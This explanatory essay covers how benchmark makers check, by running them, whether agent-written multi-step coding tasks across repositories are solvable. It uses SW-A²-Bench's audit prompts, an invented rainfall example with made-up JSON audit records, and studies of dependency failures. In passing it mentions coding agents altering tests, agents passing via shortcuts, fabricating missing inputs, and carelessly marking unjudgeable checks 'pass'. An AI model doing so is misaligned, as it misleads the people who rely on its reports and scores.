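# Checking by execution whether agent-written coding tasks across several repositories can be solved

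## What a coding task consists of and what makes it solvable

A coding agent is a language model that repeatedly reads files, runs commands, edits code and reads the output until it finishes or reaches a limit. Researchers compare coding agents using benchmarks, which are fixed collections of tasks with a pass or fail for each attempt. People used to write these tasks by hand or take them from the records of software projects. Coding agents now write some of them too, including multi-step tasks in which each step works on the output of the previous one, often with different software. Such a task can be impossible because a file is missing, a package will not install, or nobody can tell whether the result is right, and these faults can go unnoticed. In an execution audit, a person or an agent carries out the proposed task in an isolated environment before release to find out whether it works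 and whether anyone can check the result.

Benchmark makers keep needing new tasks because public tasks and their solutions can end up in the training data of later models. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes having experts write tasks privately as "resource-intensive". Benchmark makers therefore turn to agents, which can draft hundreds of tasks from existing software.

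That software is kept in repositories. A repository is a folder containing a project's code, documentation and tests, along with the history of its changes. Many are public on the hosting site GitHub. *SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) reports that the Python projects in its benchmark had an average of 3,010 files and 438,000 lines per task, excluding tests, while the developers' own fix touched about 33 lines. Most projects also have dependencies, which are other packages they need to run, often in particular versions. Benchmark makers put the code and its dependencies into a container, usually with a program called Docker. A container is an isolated set of files, programs and settings that behaves like a small separate computer and that anyone can start afresh and discard. A container that keeps commands from affecting anything outside it serves as a sandbox. A test is a short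 program that runs part of the code and compares the result with the correct one.

### The four parts

*Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (Tu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) divides a task into an instruction, an environment, a reference solution and the evaluation logic (the "checker" for short). Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of 89 hand-made tasks, stores these parts separately on disk. *On Data Engineering for Scaling LLM Terminal Capabilities* (2026) shows the layout: a text file with the instruction, a recipe for building the container, a folder for the solution and another for the tests.

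In an invented example task, a file called rainfall.pdf contains a table of one town's monthly rainfall for a year, in inches. Two repositories are available: camelot, which extracts tables from PDFs, and matplotlib, which draws charts.

The instruction is to extract the table from rainfall.pdf with camelot and save it as rainfall.csv, then draw the monthly figures as a bar chart with matplotlib and save that as rainfall.png. The environment is a container with the PDF, both repositories, their dependencies and no internet connection. The reference solution is a script of perhaps twenty lines. The makers wrote it, ran it once, and kept both the script and the two files it produced out of the container. The checker is another script that compares the twelve numbers in the agent's rainfall.csv with those in the makers' file, allowing a small difference for rounding, and then confirms that rainfall.png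 opens as an image.

### Changing a repository and using one

Many benchmark tasks require the agent to change a repository, whereas the rainfall task leaves camelot and matplotlib unchanged. Suppose camelot had a bug that dropped the last row of any table that ran over a page break. The instruction would be a user's bug report, the environment would contain camelot as it was before the fix, and the reference solution would be the developers' patch, which is a list of lines to remove and add. The checker would be the tests the developers wrote alongside the patch.

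SWE-bench, which introduced the term "fail-to-pass test", follows this pattern with bug reports and feature requests from 12 projects. *Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act* (2026) uses R for the repository before the repair and X* for the developers' patch. A fail-to-pass test fails on R and passes on R with X* applied, and a candidate task needs at least one. Other tests pass both before and after the patch, and they show whether an agent's repair broke something else. Jimenez and colleagues found a median of 51 of these per task in SWE-bench. The agent never sees either set of tests.

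A task can also require changes in several repositories. *CrossSWE* (Chen, Shi and colleagues, 2026) describes a login fault in which several cookies were merged into a single header. To fix it, one project, oauth2-proxy, had to keep the cookies as a list, and another, Higress, had to send each one separately. Patching only one of the projects did not fix the fault.

Running a fail-to-pass test before and after the patch shows that the problem exists at the start and that at least one patch removes it, as far as the test can detect. But a test can also fail at the start for an irrelevant reason. *SWE-Factory* (2025) uses the term "error2pass" for cases in which the test first crashes, for example because it tries to import a name that only the developers' patch creates. The test still flips from fail to pass when the benchmark's makers apply that patch. If a different, equally correct repair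 never creates that name, the test will crash again and the benchmark will count the repair as a failure.

Comparing before and after is nearly useless for the rainfall task, because rainfall.csv doesn't exist at the start and does after almost any attempt. *EnvX* (2025) describes how GitTaskBench, a benchmark of 54 tasks built around 18 repositories, deals with this. Its scripts first check that the expected output files exist, are not empty and are in a format the scripts can process. If so, they compare the content with a known correct output, using criteria that differ between types of output such as images and speech.

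So somebody must have produced the correct output beforehand, and this makes solvability a different problem for the two kinds of task. When a task comes from a developer's repair, the repair is evidence that the work was possible, and it was made before anyone thought of a benchmark. A task that an agent invents around camelot and matplotlib has no such evidence. Perhaps nobody has ever run camelot on that PDF, or passed its output to that plotting code. When a task chains several repositories, as in *SW-A²-Bench* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026), the same doubt applies each time one repository's output is passed to the next.

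### Three grades of solvability

"Solvable" can mean at least three things, each more demanding than the last.

A coding task can be solvable in three grades. In the first, some sequence of permitted actions leads from the environment as released to a state that the checker passes. In the second, an agent can find such a sequence from the instruction and the environment alone. In the third, a competent agent does find one within the limits on time, steps and money.

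A reference solution that passes the checker shows that a task meets grade one. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* recommends writing a reference solution for every task because it "proves that the task is solvable", and *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) likewise suggests an automatic solver to demonstrate that the set-up is correct. The proof applies only to the environment in which the solution ran. It also establishes only grade one, because whoever wrote the solution knew things that the tested agent does not. In *MLOps-Bench* (2026), for instance, the agents receive only the prompt and an editable copy of the repository, without the makers' analysis, solution or feedback from validation runs.

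A specification gap is a requirement that the checker enforces but that an agent can neither read in the instruction nor reasonably infer. Suppose the makers of the rainfall task prefer metric units, and their script multiplies every figure by 25.4 before saving it, so their stored numbers are in millimetres. They leave the instruction unchanged. The reference solution passes the checker, so the task meets grade one. But an agent that extracts the table correctly saves 3.2 for March, and it fails because the checker compares this with 81.3. The agent could have passed by converting the units, but nothing in the instruction or the container gave it a reason to.

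Judging whether an instruction meets grade two requires looking at the container as well as the instruction text, because an agent can infer requirements from what it finds there. If the container held a style guide requiring all saved data to be metric, a careful agent would find it and convert the figures, and the same instruction would meet grade two.

Even benchmarks that people have reviewed with some care can contain specification gaps. Anthropic mentions an audit of Terminal-Bench which found that a task could ask for a script without saying where to save it, while the tests looked for it at one particular path. OpenAI gives an example from SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 SWE-bench tasks that softwareengineers had screened. The bug report was about a tool that draws diagrams of Python code but ignored type annotations. The tests imported a function called `get_annotation`, a name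 that appeared in the developers' patch but not in the report. Many correct fixes therefore failed at the import, before the tests had checked any behaviour.

Reading the task description can reveal such a gap, but running the reference solution cannot, because that solution already contains the right path or function name. Staff at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, manually reviewed every description in a set of real development tasks before giving the tasks to an agent. METR's *Research Update* (2025) reports that they believed none of the tasks required private knowledge. For grade two, such a judgement by informed people is often the best evidence available.

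Grade three depends on the agent as much as on the task. Chen and colleagues cap each CrossSWE run at 300 steps and $10 of model use. On the same tasks, GPT-6.1 Sol took an average of 33 steps and Qwen3.8-Flash-Next took 182. Although these are only averages, a cap of 100 steps would presumably have left most of GPT-6.1 Sol's runs unaffected and cut off many of Qwen3.8-Flash-Next's. Calling a task solvable in this sense therefore requires specifying the agent and the limits.

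Outsiders also can't easily tell whether a task fails at grade two or at grade three. *Zero2Repo* (2026), a benchmark of 17 tasks in which agents build a whole repository from scratch, includes only tasks for which a reference implementation passed the tests, so all 17 meet grade one. Yet none of the 18 combinations of model and supporting software solved one of these tasks, in one counted run each. The task may be very hard, or it may contain a requirement that nobody could have guessed. Anthropic's rule of thumb for frontier models is that a task is more likely broken than too difficult if none of many trials succeeds, but 18 single runs by systems of varying strength are rather weak evidence for applying it.

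None of the three grades guarantees that a pass means the agent did the job. An agent could read the twelve rainfall figures off the page and type them into a file without running camelot, and the checker would still pass the table. Zhu and colleagues define a valid task as one that is solvable "if and only if" the agent has the capability under test. This excludes impossible tasks, which even a capable agent can't solve, as well as tasks with shortcuts that let an agent pass without the capability.

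### Three faults and two directions of error

One of three recurring faults in agent-written tasks is an infeasible step, which no agent can carry out as described. For example, a task might require the agent to read rainfall.pdf from camelot's examples folder when the folder has no such file, or a table on page nine of a six-page document.

A broken dependency stops the software from running. For example, the supplied versions of camelot and matplotlib might need incompatible versions of a third package. The fault can also appear long after release, if the task downloads something that its owner later changes or withdraws. Zhu and colleagues therefore advise task makers to state package versions and freeze the environment at release. With internet access, a resourceful agent may be able to get past a version conflict by installing an older version, though this takes extra time and steps.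 The rainfall container has no internet connection, so the same conflict would make that task impossible.

The third fault is an unverifiable outcome. If the makers added "and describe the main trend" to the rainfall instruction, they would need a way to tell a good description from a poor one. *A Matter of TASTE* (2026) counts a task as verifiable only if an automatic check can establish success without subjective judgement. Others accept a language model as judge, and Zhu and colleagues recommend first measuring how accurate and consistent that judge is. With this fault, unlike a missing file, every step may run perfectly and the checker may pass the result, but the pass gives no information about whether the agent succeeded.

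A task is defective if its pass or fail does not show whether the agent did what the instruction asked. A checker can fail correct work, as with the table in inches, or pass bad work. The rainfall checker confirms only that rainfall.png opens as an image, so a blank white rectangle passes. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports both errors in SWE-Bench Pro, a harder successor to SWE-bench Verified, where some tests enforced details absent from the prompt and others covered so little of the requested feature that incomplete repairs passed.

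The second direction can inflate the score of an agent that does nothing. τ-bench simulates customer service, and some of its airline tasks are deliberately impossible, such as changing a non-refundable ticket, to test whether an agent will refuse. Zhu and colleagues found that a program returning empty responses passed 38% of the airline tasks, more than an agent built on GPT-4o did.

Wrongful passes are also easier to miss, because people tend to investigate failures. For example, OpenAI audited 138 SWE-bench Verified tasks that it picked because its o3 model had not solved them consistently over 64 runs. Such a sample will expose tests that are too strict far more readily than ones that are too lax.

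## How agents write multi-step tasks across repositories

Chen and colleagues had agents write the tasks for SW-A²-Bench and printed the prompts in their appendix, so readers can follow the process closely. The benchmark measures whether a coding agent can turn a repository into a "software agent", a program that takes requests in ordinary language and carries them out with the repository's code. Other agents find the program through its agent card, a published description of its skills, and send it work over A2A, a protocol for communication between agents.

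The team chose 35 GitHub repositories in 9 domains. Nine of them process images or video, and seven, including camelot, extract text from documents. Web frameworks and financial backtesting have one repository each. To test the software agents, the team needed tasks that required each repository's own functions. After checking the tasks, they kept 336 that use one repository and 186 that pass data through several.

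### Ten tasks from one repository

For a single repository, a coding agent starts with the README, the file that explains what the software does and how to run it. The agent summarises the repository's main capabilities, notes whether there is a ready-made demonstration, and proposes ten simple tasks. Each task must run from start to finish and produce a file. Chen and colleagues rule out model training, other heavy computation, and anything that needs Docker, an outside service or a secret key. They also tell the agent to reuse the demonstration's inputs where it can.

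The same agent then writes a specification for each task, with a description, the inputs, the expected file and a log of the commands it ran when it tried the task itself. The tested agent never sees that log. The writing agent runs every task again to extract what a judge should look for, and deletes any task it cannot complete. It then collects the remaining tasks in one file, with a precise description and a deliberately vague one for each.

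If the agent proposed ten tasks for every repository, the team started with 350 and kept 96% of them. That yield is high, but the tasks are simple and often copy a demonstration the developers already had working.

### From a list of repositories to a chain

A "search agent" writes the tasks that span several repositories. It receives a list of all 35 repositories, with a link and a one-line description of each. The printed prompt specifies three tasks of exactly three steps each, ideally with a different repository at each step. The agent has to pick repositories that complement one another, so that the first turns an input file into an artifact the next can use. It must name the repository, action and output for every step, and the final result must be checkable.

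The strictest rules are about input files, which should come from the repositories' own tests, READMEs or examples. If a person has to fetch a file, the agent must give its exact location and leave the person no choices to make: "Treat me like a robot with no autonomy." If the agent doesn't have enough information, it must drop the task idea rather than invent anything.

The agent delivers each task as a JSON record, a text format with named fields. The right-hand column below gives example values for an invented chain of three repositories from the list. First, camelot extracts a table of rainfall by town from a PDF. Next, RapidFuzz, a library for approximate text matching, merges rows whose town names differ by a letter or two. Then bottle, a small web framework, turns the merged table into a web page.

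| Field | What the search agent writes | Rainfall chain |
|---|---|---|
| `task_name`, `goal` | A title and the overall purpose | Publish a clean rainfall table |
| `repo_used` | For each repository: name, guessed domain, reason for choosing it, core capabilities, inputs and outputs, and how to run it | camelot: document parsing; PDF in, CSV out; command line |
| `required_repos` | The repositories the task cannot do without | camelot, RapidFuzz, bottle |
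| `multi_hop_logic` | The whole flow of data, in prose | PDF to table to merged table to web page |
| `steps` | For each step: number, repository, action, expected output, and why this repository | Step 2: RapidFuzz; merge near-identical town names; `merged.csv` |
| `final_artifact` | The end product | `report.html` |
| `verification` | A list of checks on the result | `report.html` exists; the script's return code is 0 |

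The verification list covers the task as a whole. The prompt's sample checks test whether a file exists, a JSON file has a certain field, a log contains a keyword, and a script ended without an error. An empty rainfall page could pass both checks in the table. Each step also has an `expected_output`, but this is a prose phrase with no check attached. *Multi-step SWE* (2026) instead uses a format in which every step has its own instruction, checker and reference solution, and the agent begins each step in the workspace it left after the previous one. Tasks in this format take more work to write, but a failure can be traced to a particular step.

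A second agent, the "code agent", takes over once the record exists. The paper gives two accounts of how the agents divide the work. In the main text, the search agent only finds repositories that go together, and the code agent studies each one and builds the workflow. In the printed prompts, the search agent writes the whole chain, and the code agent runs and audits it and is explicitly told not to redesign the task.

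This matters because the two writers would know different things. A code agent that has studied each repository has seen what the software accepts and produces. The search agent is allowed to infer what a repository does from its name, and doesn't have to open the README and tests of those it selects. The printed prompts are presumably closer to what happened, since they look like the text the agents received, but they can't be complete either. They specify exactly three steps "for this round", but the success rates that Chen and colleagues report by length are consistent with 98 tasks of two or three steps, 61 of four or five, and 27 of six or more, so other rounds must have used other lengths.

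### Where faults enter

The field `guessed_domain` is accurately named, since its content is a guess. The one-line descriptions help, because few people would guess from the names that bottle serves web pages or that Bolt looks for security holes in websites. But one line is too short to explain a program's limits. Suppose camelot could read only PDFs that contain actual text, and the rainfall PDF was a scan. The description in the prompt, "Structured table extraction from PDFs", would still seem to match perfectly, but the first step would be infeasible. The rule against invention would do little to prevent this, because an agent that believes its guess has no reason to drop the idea. The same prompt also lets an uncertain agent make "conservative inferences", which is in tension with the instruction to abandon a task when information is short.

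The benchmark's results show how short descriptions can mislead. In one experiment, a coordinating agent had to assign each step to a software agent using only the agent cards. It chose speechbrain, a general speech toolkit, over the more specialised spleeter, which separates vocals from music, because speechbrain's card was so broad. The cards for two chemistry repositories both read "Generic software agent". These were mistakes in assigning work, but a search agent that picks repositories from a list faces much the same problem.

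One remedy is to record which claims somebody has checked. *Gym-Anything* (2026) describes a pipeline that writes long tasks for 200 pieces of software. The pipeline includes an audit that uses commands or screenshots as evidence to label each claim behind a task "verified", "contradicted" or "unverified". The SW-A²-Bench record has no comparable labels at the writing stage, so a capability the agent read about in the tests looks the same as one it assumed.

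Missing inputs are a second source of faults. An agent can easily make up a path such as `tests/files/rainfall.pdf`, because test folders often contain sample PDFs. An input can also be missing partway through a chain. Chen and colleagues require each step to take the previous step's output as its only valid input. If RapidFuzz turned out to need an official list of town names to match against, neither camelot nor any other step would supply it.

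Some repositories also require the user to download a trained model. Segment Anything, which outlines objects in images, and Stable Diffusion, which generates images, do nothing useful without their weights, the large files of numbers learned in training. The list also includes yt-dlp and MediaCrawler, which fetch content from video and social media sites, so a task built on them can stop working when a site changes. The rules for single-repository tasks exclude outside services and secret keys, but the printed prompt for chains has no such rule.

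Tasks of this sort were common even among those the team kept. Chen and colleagues rate their single-repository tasks on four yes-or-no indicators of difficulty. One covers special system software, models over 100 MB and network access beyond ordinary package installation. Another covers output that can vary between runs. The published success rates imply that 106 of the 336 tasks meet at least three of the four indicators, so each of those 106 must meet at least one of these two.

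The last source of faults is the hand-over between steps. Suppose camelot saves a table whose columns are named 0 and 1, but the second step merges rows by a column called "town". Each step works when tried separately, but they fail together, and describing the file as "a CSV of rainfall by town" doesn't reveal the mismatch. In SW-A²-Bench's experiments, a generated tool for Segment Anything had a similar internal mismatch. It expected objects but received text, so it rejected every valid request.

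Many mismatches require only a few extra commands, since a competent agent can rename a column. The serious mismatches are those that lose information. If camelot's step saved the table as a picture, RapidFuzz would have no text to match, and the agent could continue only by reading the picture with other software that the task never mentions.

### The arithmetic of chains

A chain works only if an agent can carry out every step as described. If each step meets this condition with probability p, independently of the others, then a chain of n steps works with probability pⁿ. For example, a five-step chain with p = 0.95 works with probability 0.95⁵ ≈ 0.77, and a six-step chain with p = 0.90 works with probability 0.90⁶ ≈ 0.53.

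These values of p are illustrative, but they show that a task writer must be highly reliable at each step to produce sound long tasks. At p = 0.90, the makers of a benchmark would have to propose about 51 six-step tasks to get 27 sound ones, the number of tasks in SW-A²-Bench with six or more steps. For 90% of six-step proposals to be sound, p would have to be about 0.983.

Counting only the steps may also overestimate the chance that the whole task works, because a hand-over can fail even when the steps on either side are fine. A task with five steps has four hand-overs. If each of these nine parts works independently with probability 0.95, the whole task works with probability 0.95⁹ ≈ 0.63.

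Independence is a simplification, because faults often share a cause. A container without internet access breaks every step that needs a download, and one misread README can spoil two steps that use the same repository. Shared causes concentrate the faults in fewer tasks. In the extreme case, one container in ten is so broken that nothing runs, and everything works in the other nine. Each step is then sound with probability 0.90, and so is the whole six-step chain. At the opposite extreme, no two faults fall in the same task, and the chain is sound with probability 1 − 6 × 0.10 = 0.40. So when each step is sound with probability 0.90, the probability for a six-step chain can be anywhere from 0.40 to 0.90, and it is 0.53 if faults are independent.

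The exact formula multiplies the chance that step one is sound by the chance that step two is sound given that step one is, and so on. This is a better guide to how tasks go wrong. An agent that writes step four without having seen the output of step three has to guess the contents of a file that doesn't exist yet. An agent that can read the file is much less likely to be wrong, so the conditional probability for that step is higher.

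Success rates in SW-A²-Bench fall steeply with task length. OpenHands, one of the four coding systems tested, generated software agents from the repositories. These agents completed 63% of the tasks with two or three steps, 34% of those with four or five, and 11% (3 of 27) of the longest. If every step had the same chance of success, the 63% figure would imply a success rate at six steps of 25% if the short tasks all had two steps, or 40% if they all had three. The actual rate is lower, perhaps because some of the longest tasks have more than six steps or because their steps are harder. Undetected faults in the tasks would also lower it, and the success rates alone aren't enough to tell these explanations apart.

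A longer chain of steps doesn't necessarily test more. The *Gym-Anything* pipeline rejects as artificially hard any task that merely repeats the same operation many times. Such a task still has as many places to break as any other chain of the same length.

### Other ways of making synthetic tasks

*CrossSWE* mines its 171 tasks from developers' real changes. Several other methods can also generate tasks without basing one guess on another.

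One way to write such a task is to start with working software and break it. *SWE-Hub* (2026), from Baidu's Qianfan Team, describes a system in which one set of agents builds a container where a repository's test suite will run. A "Bug Agent" then looks for code that the tests exercise and that other modules depend on. It picks a plausible motive for changing that code, such as making it faster or simpler, and rewrites a block. The new code still compiles but breaks an assumption made elsewhere, for example that a list arrives in sorted order. Some of these faults come from one edit whose effects appear in a distant module, and others come from edits to several modules, where each edit looks reasonable on its own.

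The system keeps a fault only if at least one test passes without it and fails with it, the reverse of SWE-bench's fail-to-pass check. An "Issue Agent" then writes a report like one a user might send, with symptoms and steps to reproduce them, and a filter rejects reports that reveal the cause.

A solution exists, because the original code is one. But the report describes only symptoms, so it may leave a specification gap. The method also misses any fault that the existing tests don't catch, and the Qianfan Team point out that these may be the subtlest. *SWE-Hub* has two further product lines. SWE-Scale makes large numbers of small local faults, such as a swapped operator. SWE-Architect empties the function bodies in part of a working repository, and the solver must rewrite them from a requirements document. All three product lines stay inside one repository, so the Bug Agent's cross-module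 faults test coordination between parts of one project and never require two separately installed packages to work together.

*Training Versatile Coding Agents in Synthetic Environments* (Zhu, Gandhi and Neubig, 2025) describes SWE-Playground, a system in which a language model invents a Python project, such as a small database engine, instead of using an existing repository. The project must run from the command line, handle only text, and implement its core algorithms without ready-made libraries. The model divides the project into at most five phases, then into modules, then into tasks about the size of one pull request, the set of changes a developer submits for review at one time. Each task lists the earlier tasks it depends on, and no task may call an outside service.

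One agent creates an empty skeleton for the project, another writes the tests for a task, and then an agent writes the code. The system restores the original tests before the final run, in case the coding agent has altered them. It alternates between writing tests and writing code, so the agent writing tests for a later task can look at the finished code from earlier ones. This removes much of the guesswork involved in writing the whole chain of tasks at once. The team collected 704 trajectories from 28 projects for training other models. Of these, 280 came from building the projects, and the rest came from variants such as repairing a bug that an agent had planted.

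Agents write everything in a SWE-Playground project, so no outside file, such as a sample PDF, can be missing from it. But this approach leaves specification gaps. The test-writing agent is instructed to be as strict as possible, and Zhu and colleagues found that passing its tests without seeing them would be "exceptionally difficult", so they let the coding agent read them. This works for training data, but in a benchmark with hidden tests, many of the same tasks would probably not be solvable from the instruction and environment alone.

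A newer method, *Terminal-Universe* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), connects two codebases. It uses recordings of earlier agents' sessions to rebuild the files they worked on. An agent then profiles what each rebuilt codebase can do, and a language model looks for pairs in which one lacks a function that the other has. The task is to add that function to the first codebase, using the second as a read-only example, so no output file has to pass from one to the other. The agent that writes the task must first confirm that the function is missing, which guards against choosing a codebase by its name.

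Wu and colleagues used Qwen3.7-Max to produce solutions. It passed 49.2% of these paired tasks on the first attempt, compared with 72.3% of tasks within one codebase. The researchers attribute the drop to difficulty, and the paired tasks did take more work, with a median of 38 tool calls compared with 20. But agents also wrote the tests used to grade the solutions, so some of the gap could come from faulty tests.

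*POSEIDON* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reverses the usual order by running the code before writing the task. A language model combines related files in a scientific repository into one script that performs a complete analysis. The system runs each script in a sandbox and discards those that fail. The model then writes tasks based on the steps the remaining scripts executed. A task may ask for the whole analysis, one part of it, or the repair of a script with a missing function or a planted error. Running the corresponding piece of code produces the reference answer.

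A second model checks each draft and returns the faulty ones with comments, for up to three rounds. Of the drafts that failed the first check, 49.4% passed after revision. The process yielded 97,659 tasks from 7,110 repositories. The method only works when someone has already written the complete analysis, and each task stays within one repository. No such script exists for the chain from camelot through RapidFuzz to bottle, so the only way to find out whether the three work together is to carry out the chain.

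## The case for running every task before release

An agent can describe every step of a chain in the right vocabulary, with sensible file names and formats, whether or not the chain works. Those who favour running every task before release argue that reading the description can't show whether it works, because the description contains only what its author believed about the software. Whether a package installs, or one program's output suits the next, depends on thousands of files that the description leaves out. The tested agent will have to deal with those files, so somebody should try the task on them first. Even to find a simple fault, such as a reference to a table on page nine of a six-page PDF, someone has to open the PDF, which is already a small part of running the task.

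In *FACET*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured how often tasks that look finished turn out to be broken. They gave three task-writing methods the same language model and the same 500 pairs of "skills", which are reusable written instructions for agents. They counted a task package as complete if it had all the required files, and as valid if the container built, the reference solution ran and the checker accepted the result. The simplest method produced 437 complete packages, of which 78 were valid. Their reproduction of the method in *TerminalWorld* (2026), which turns recordings of people's terminal sessions into tasks, produced 449 complete packages, of which 139 were valid. Their own method produced 395, of which 350 were valid.

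Better writing doesn't explain all of that last figure. Only 182 of the 350 passed at first, and the other 168 passed after the system repaired them using the errors from a failed run. A solvable task can also fail because its reference solution or checker is wrong, so these numbers probably overstate how many tasks were impossible. But a full set of files was clearly a poor sign that a task worked.

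### The execution audit in SW-A²-Bench

In their published prompt, Chen and colleagues tell the code agent to find out whether a multi-step task works in the current environment, rather than "forcing all steps to run no matter what".

The agent works in a directory with four parts. `data.json` contains the search agent's task record, and `code_repos/` contains the repositories, each normally with its own virtual environment (a private set of Python packages). The agent saves every file it produces in `artifact/` and every log in `traj_log/`. It must treat the search agent's summaries of the repositories as hints and rely on the actual code, READMEs and tests.

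If camelot and RapidFuzz need incompatible versions of a third package, both can still run in separate virtual environments, provided they exchange only files. The released task needs the same separation, or the conflict will return.

The agent carries out the steps in order, translating each prose action into commands and explaining the translation in a field called `interpretation`. Each step must read the files that the previous step actually produced, so the agent can't work around a broken hand-over by writing the expected contents itself. For every command, the agent records the text, the directory, the exit code (normally zero when a program ends without an error) and the paths of separate logs for ordinary output and errors.

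The agent may make small repairs, such as to a path or parameter, if it records the reason. If a Python package is missing, it may install the minimum that the repository's own files require. But if it can't find a file that the task names, it must note where it looked and stop, because Chen and colleagues regard this as "a serious flaw in the task design". It may also stop if it concludes after several attempts that nobody could satisfy the dependencies or that the task makes no sense.

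At the end, the agent writes `data_execution.json`. The field `task_verification` is true if the agent considers the task basically executable, even with minor failures, and false if it has found a serious problem. A summary gives the reasons. The agent marks each check in the search agent's list "pass", "fail" or "not_applicable" and adds evidence, such as a file's size. It can also ask the search agent to make changes, such as supplying a missing detail or replacing a file. According to the prompt, a failed run is useful as long as the record is real. People reviewed the tasks after these runs.

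### One chain, audited four times

The rainfall chain shows what such records look like. In it, camelot extracts the table, RapidFuzz merges misspelt town names, and bottle makes the web page. The field names come from Chen and colleagues' prompt, but the contents are made up.

In the successful audit, camelot extracts 14 rows and names the columns 0 and 1. Step 2 needs a column called "town", so the agent renames the columns and notes the repair. It then writes a short script that calls RapidFuzz. The script merges two misspelt rows into their neighbours, which leaves 12 towns, and bottle produces the page. This is the record, cut down to step 2 and the verdict:

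```json
{
  "task_name": "Publish a clean rainfall table",
  "status": "success",
  "steps": [{
    "step": 2,
    "repo": "RapidFuzz",
    "interpretation": "Renamed columns 0 and 1 to town and rainfall, then merged near-identical names",
    "commands": [{
      "cmd": "source .venv/bin/activate && uv run python ../../artifact/merge.py",
      "cwd": "./code_repos/RapidFuzz",
      "exit_code": 0,
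      "stdout_log": "traj_log/rainfall/step2_cmd1_out.log",
      "stderr_log": "traj_log/rainfall/step2_cmd1_err.log"
    }],
    "artifacts": [{"path": "artifact/merged.csv",
                   "description": "12 towns; input to step 3"}],
    "verification": [{"item": "merged.csv exists", "result": "pass",
                      "evidence": "13 lines, including the header"}]
  }],
  "task_verification": true,
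  "task_verification_summary": "All three steps ran and both final checks passed."
}
```

Now suppose step 2 is infeasible. The task says to match the names against an official list, `tests/data/towns.csv`, in the RapidFuzz repository, and there is no such file. Step 1 succeeds as before. The agent then searches for the list, finds nothing and stops:

```json
{
  "status": "partial_success",
  "multi_hop_flow": "Step 1 produced rainfall.csv. Execution stopped at step 2.",
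  "steps": [{
    "step": 2,
    "commands": [{"cmd": "find . -name 'towns*'",
                  "cwd": "./code_repos/RapidFuzz", "exit_code": 0}],
    "artifacts": [],
    "verification": [{"item": "towns.csv exists", "result": "fail",
                      "evidence": "The search returned no files"}]
  }],
  "task_verification": false,
  "task_verification_summary": "Step 2 names a file that the repository does not contain.",
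  "clarification_requests_if_any": ["Name an existing list of towns, or merge the names without one."]
}
```

The exit code is 0 even though the step failed, because the search command ran normally and found nothing. That's why the record needs evidence as well as exit codes. To finish the task, an agent could have made up a list from the names in the PDF. The whole chain would have run, but every agent tested later would have had to make up a list too.

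In the third audit a dependency is broken. Suppose this version of camelot needs Ghostscript, a separate program that processes PDFs, and the container doesn't have it. The agent uses uv, a program that installs Python packages and runs code with them. But uv can't supply Ghostscript, which isn't a Python package, so the agent stops at step 1:

```json
{
  "status": "failed",
  "steps": [{
    "step": 1,
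    "commands": [{
      "cmd": "source .venv/bin/activate && uv run camelot --format csv --output ../../artifact/rainfall.csv lattice tests/files/rainfall.pdf",
      "cwd": "./code_repos/camelot", "exit_code": 1,
      "stderr_log": "traj_log/rainfall/step1_cmd1_err.log"
    }],
    "artifacts": []
  }],
  "task_verification": false,
  "task_verification_summary": "camelot cannot read the table because Ghostscript is missing.",
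  "clarification_requests_if_any": ["Add Ghostscript to the container."]
}
```

Here the makers can keep the task as written and change only the container, but to fix the missing list of towns they would have to change the task itself.

In the last audit the outcome is unverifiable. The search agent has added a check that the page "presents the data clearly". All three steps run without trouble:

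```json
{
  "status": "success",
  "overall_verification": {"items": [
    {"item": "report.html exists", "result": "pass", "evidence": "2,310 bytes"},
    {"item": "The page presents the data clearly", "result": "not_applicable",
     "evidence": "The task gives no criterion for clarity"}
  ]},
  "task_verification": true,
  "clarification_requests_if_any": ["Replace this check with one that a script can make, such as one table row per town."]
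}
```

The verdict is true because Chen and colleagues define it by whether the task runs. Their examples of serious problems include missing files, unavailable dependencies and contradictory designs, but not a result that nobody can judge. A cautious agent might still return false, but a careless one might glance at the page and write "pass" because it looks clear. The audit is therefore much weaker against this fault than against the other two, and anyone who keeps tasks based on the verdict alone will miss the request at the bottom.

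### How dependencies break

Most dependency faults are more complicated than one missing program. *BeyondSWE* (2026), a benchmark whose tasks go beyond fixing bugs in one repository, lists four common causes in older repositories: decayed dependencies, unavailable packages, outdated programming interfaces and missing system libraries. For this benchmark, an agent starts in a bare Ubuntu container and installs what is missing until the existing tests run. It often has to add compilers and libraries that are missing from the repository's dependency list.

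*SETUPX* (Zhou, Ren and colleagues, 2026) studied set-up in 100 Python repositories and sorted the failures into incompatible versions, missing build tools or system libraries, incomplete installation, and verification that doesn't suit the project. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, failed to set up 27 of the repositories. Incomplete installation played a part in 37% of these failures, unsuitable verification in 26%, incompatible versions in 22% and missing tools or libraries in 19%. Some failures belong to more than one group.

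ERPNext, a business application built on the Frappe framework, is an example of a version conflict. Its newest source code required Python 3.14, but the container had Python 3.11. When the agent Qwen Code tried to install it, the installation failed because Python 3.11 didn't support some of the syntax. SetupX, Zhou and colleagues' system, got further by installing Python 3.13 and an older release of Frappe. Both packages then loaded, but the database never started and listing the tests produced 171 errors. In an audit, switching to an older release would be more than a small repair, because the task would then be about different software.

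Many projects have a lock file, which fixes the exact version of every package. In fhempy, a home-automation project, the locked versions conflicted. An agent called Repo2Run repeated similar commands and then installed the packages without the lock file. This changed their versions and caused further errors.

Other software installs correctly but needs a second program running beside it. The Python client for TerminusDB, a database, can't do much without a TerminusDB server. SetupX started a server and ran the client's integration tests, and 122 passed. Qwen Code also started the server, but finished after confirming that the test program could find the tests, without running the ones that used the server. In another of its runs, a process left over from an earlier project was using the network port that the new project needed.

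A successful run may depend on something left over in the container, which is a reason to repeat it in a fresh one. *BeyondSWE* turns the agent's successful commands into a recipe, builds the container from it, runs the tests five times and discards tasks whose results vary. Shi and colleagues also accept a task only after it has passed from a clean start. Chen and colleagues' audit agent logs its installation commands, so they could rebuild the container and rerun the tests too, but the agent's prompt doesn't ask for a second run. Without one, a package that the agent installed during the audit could be missing from the released environment.

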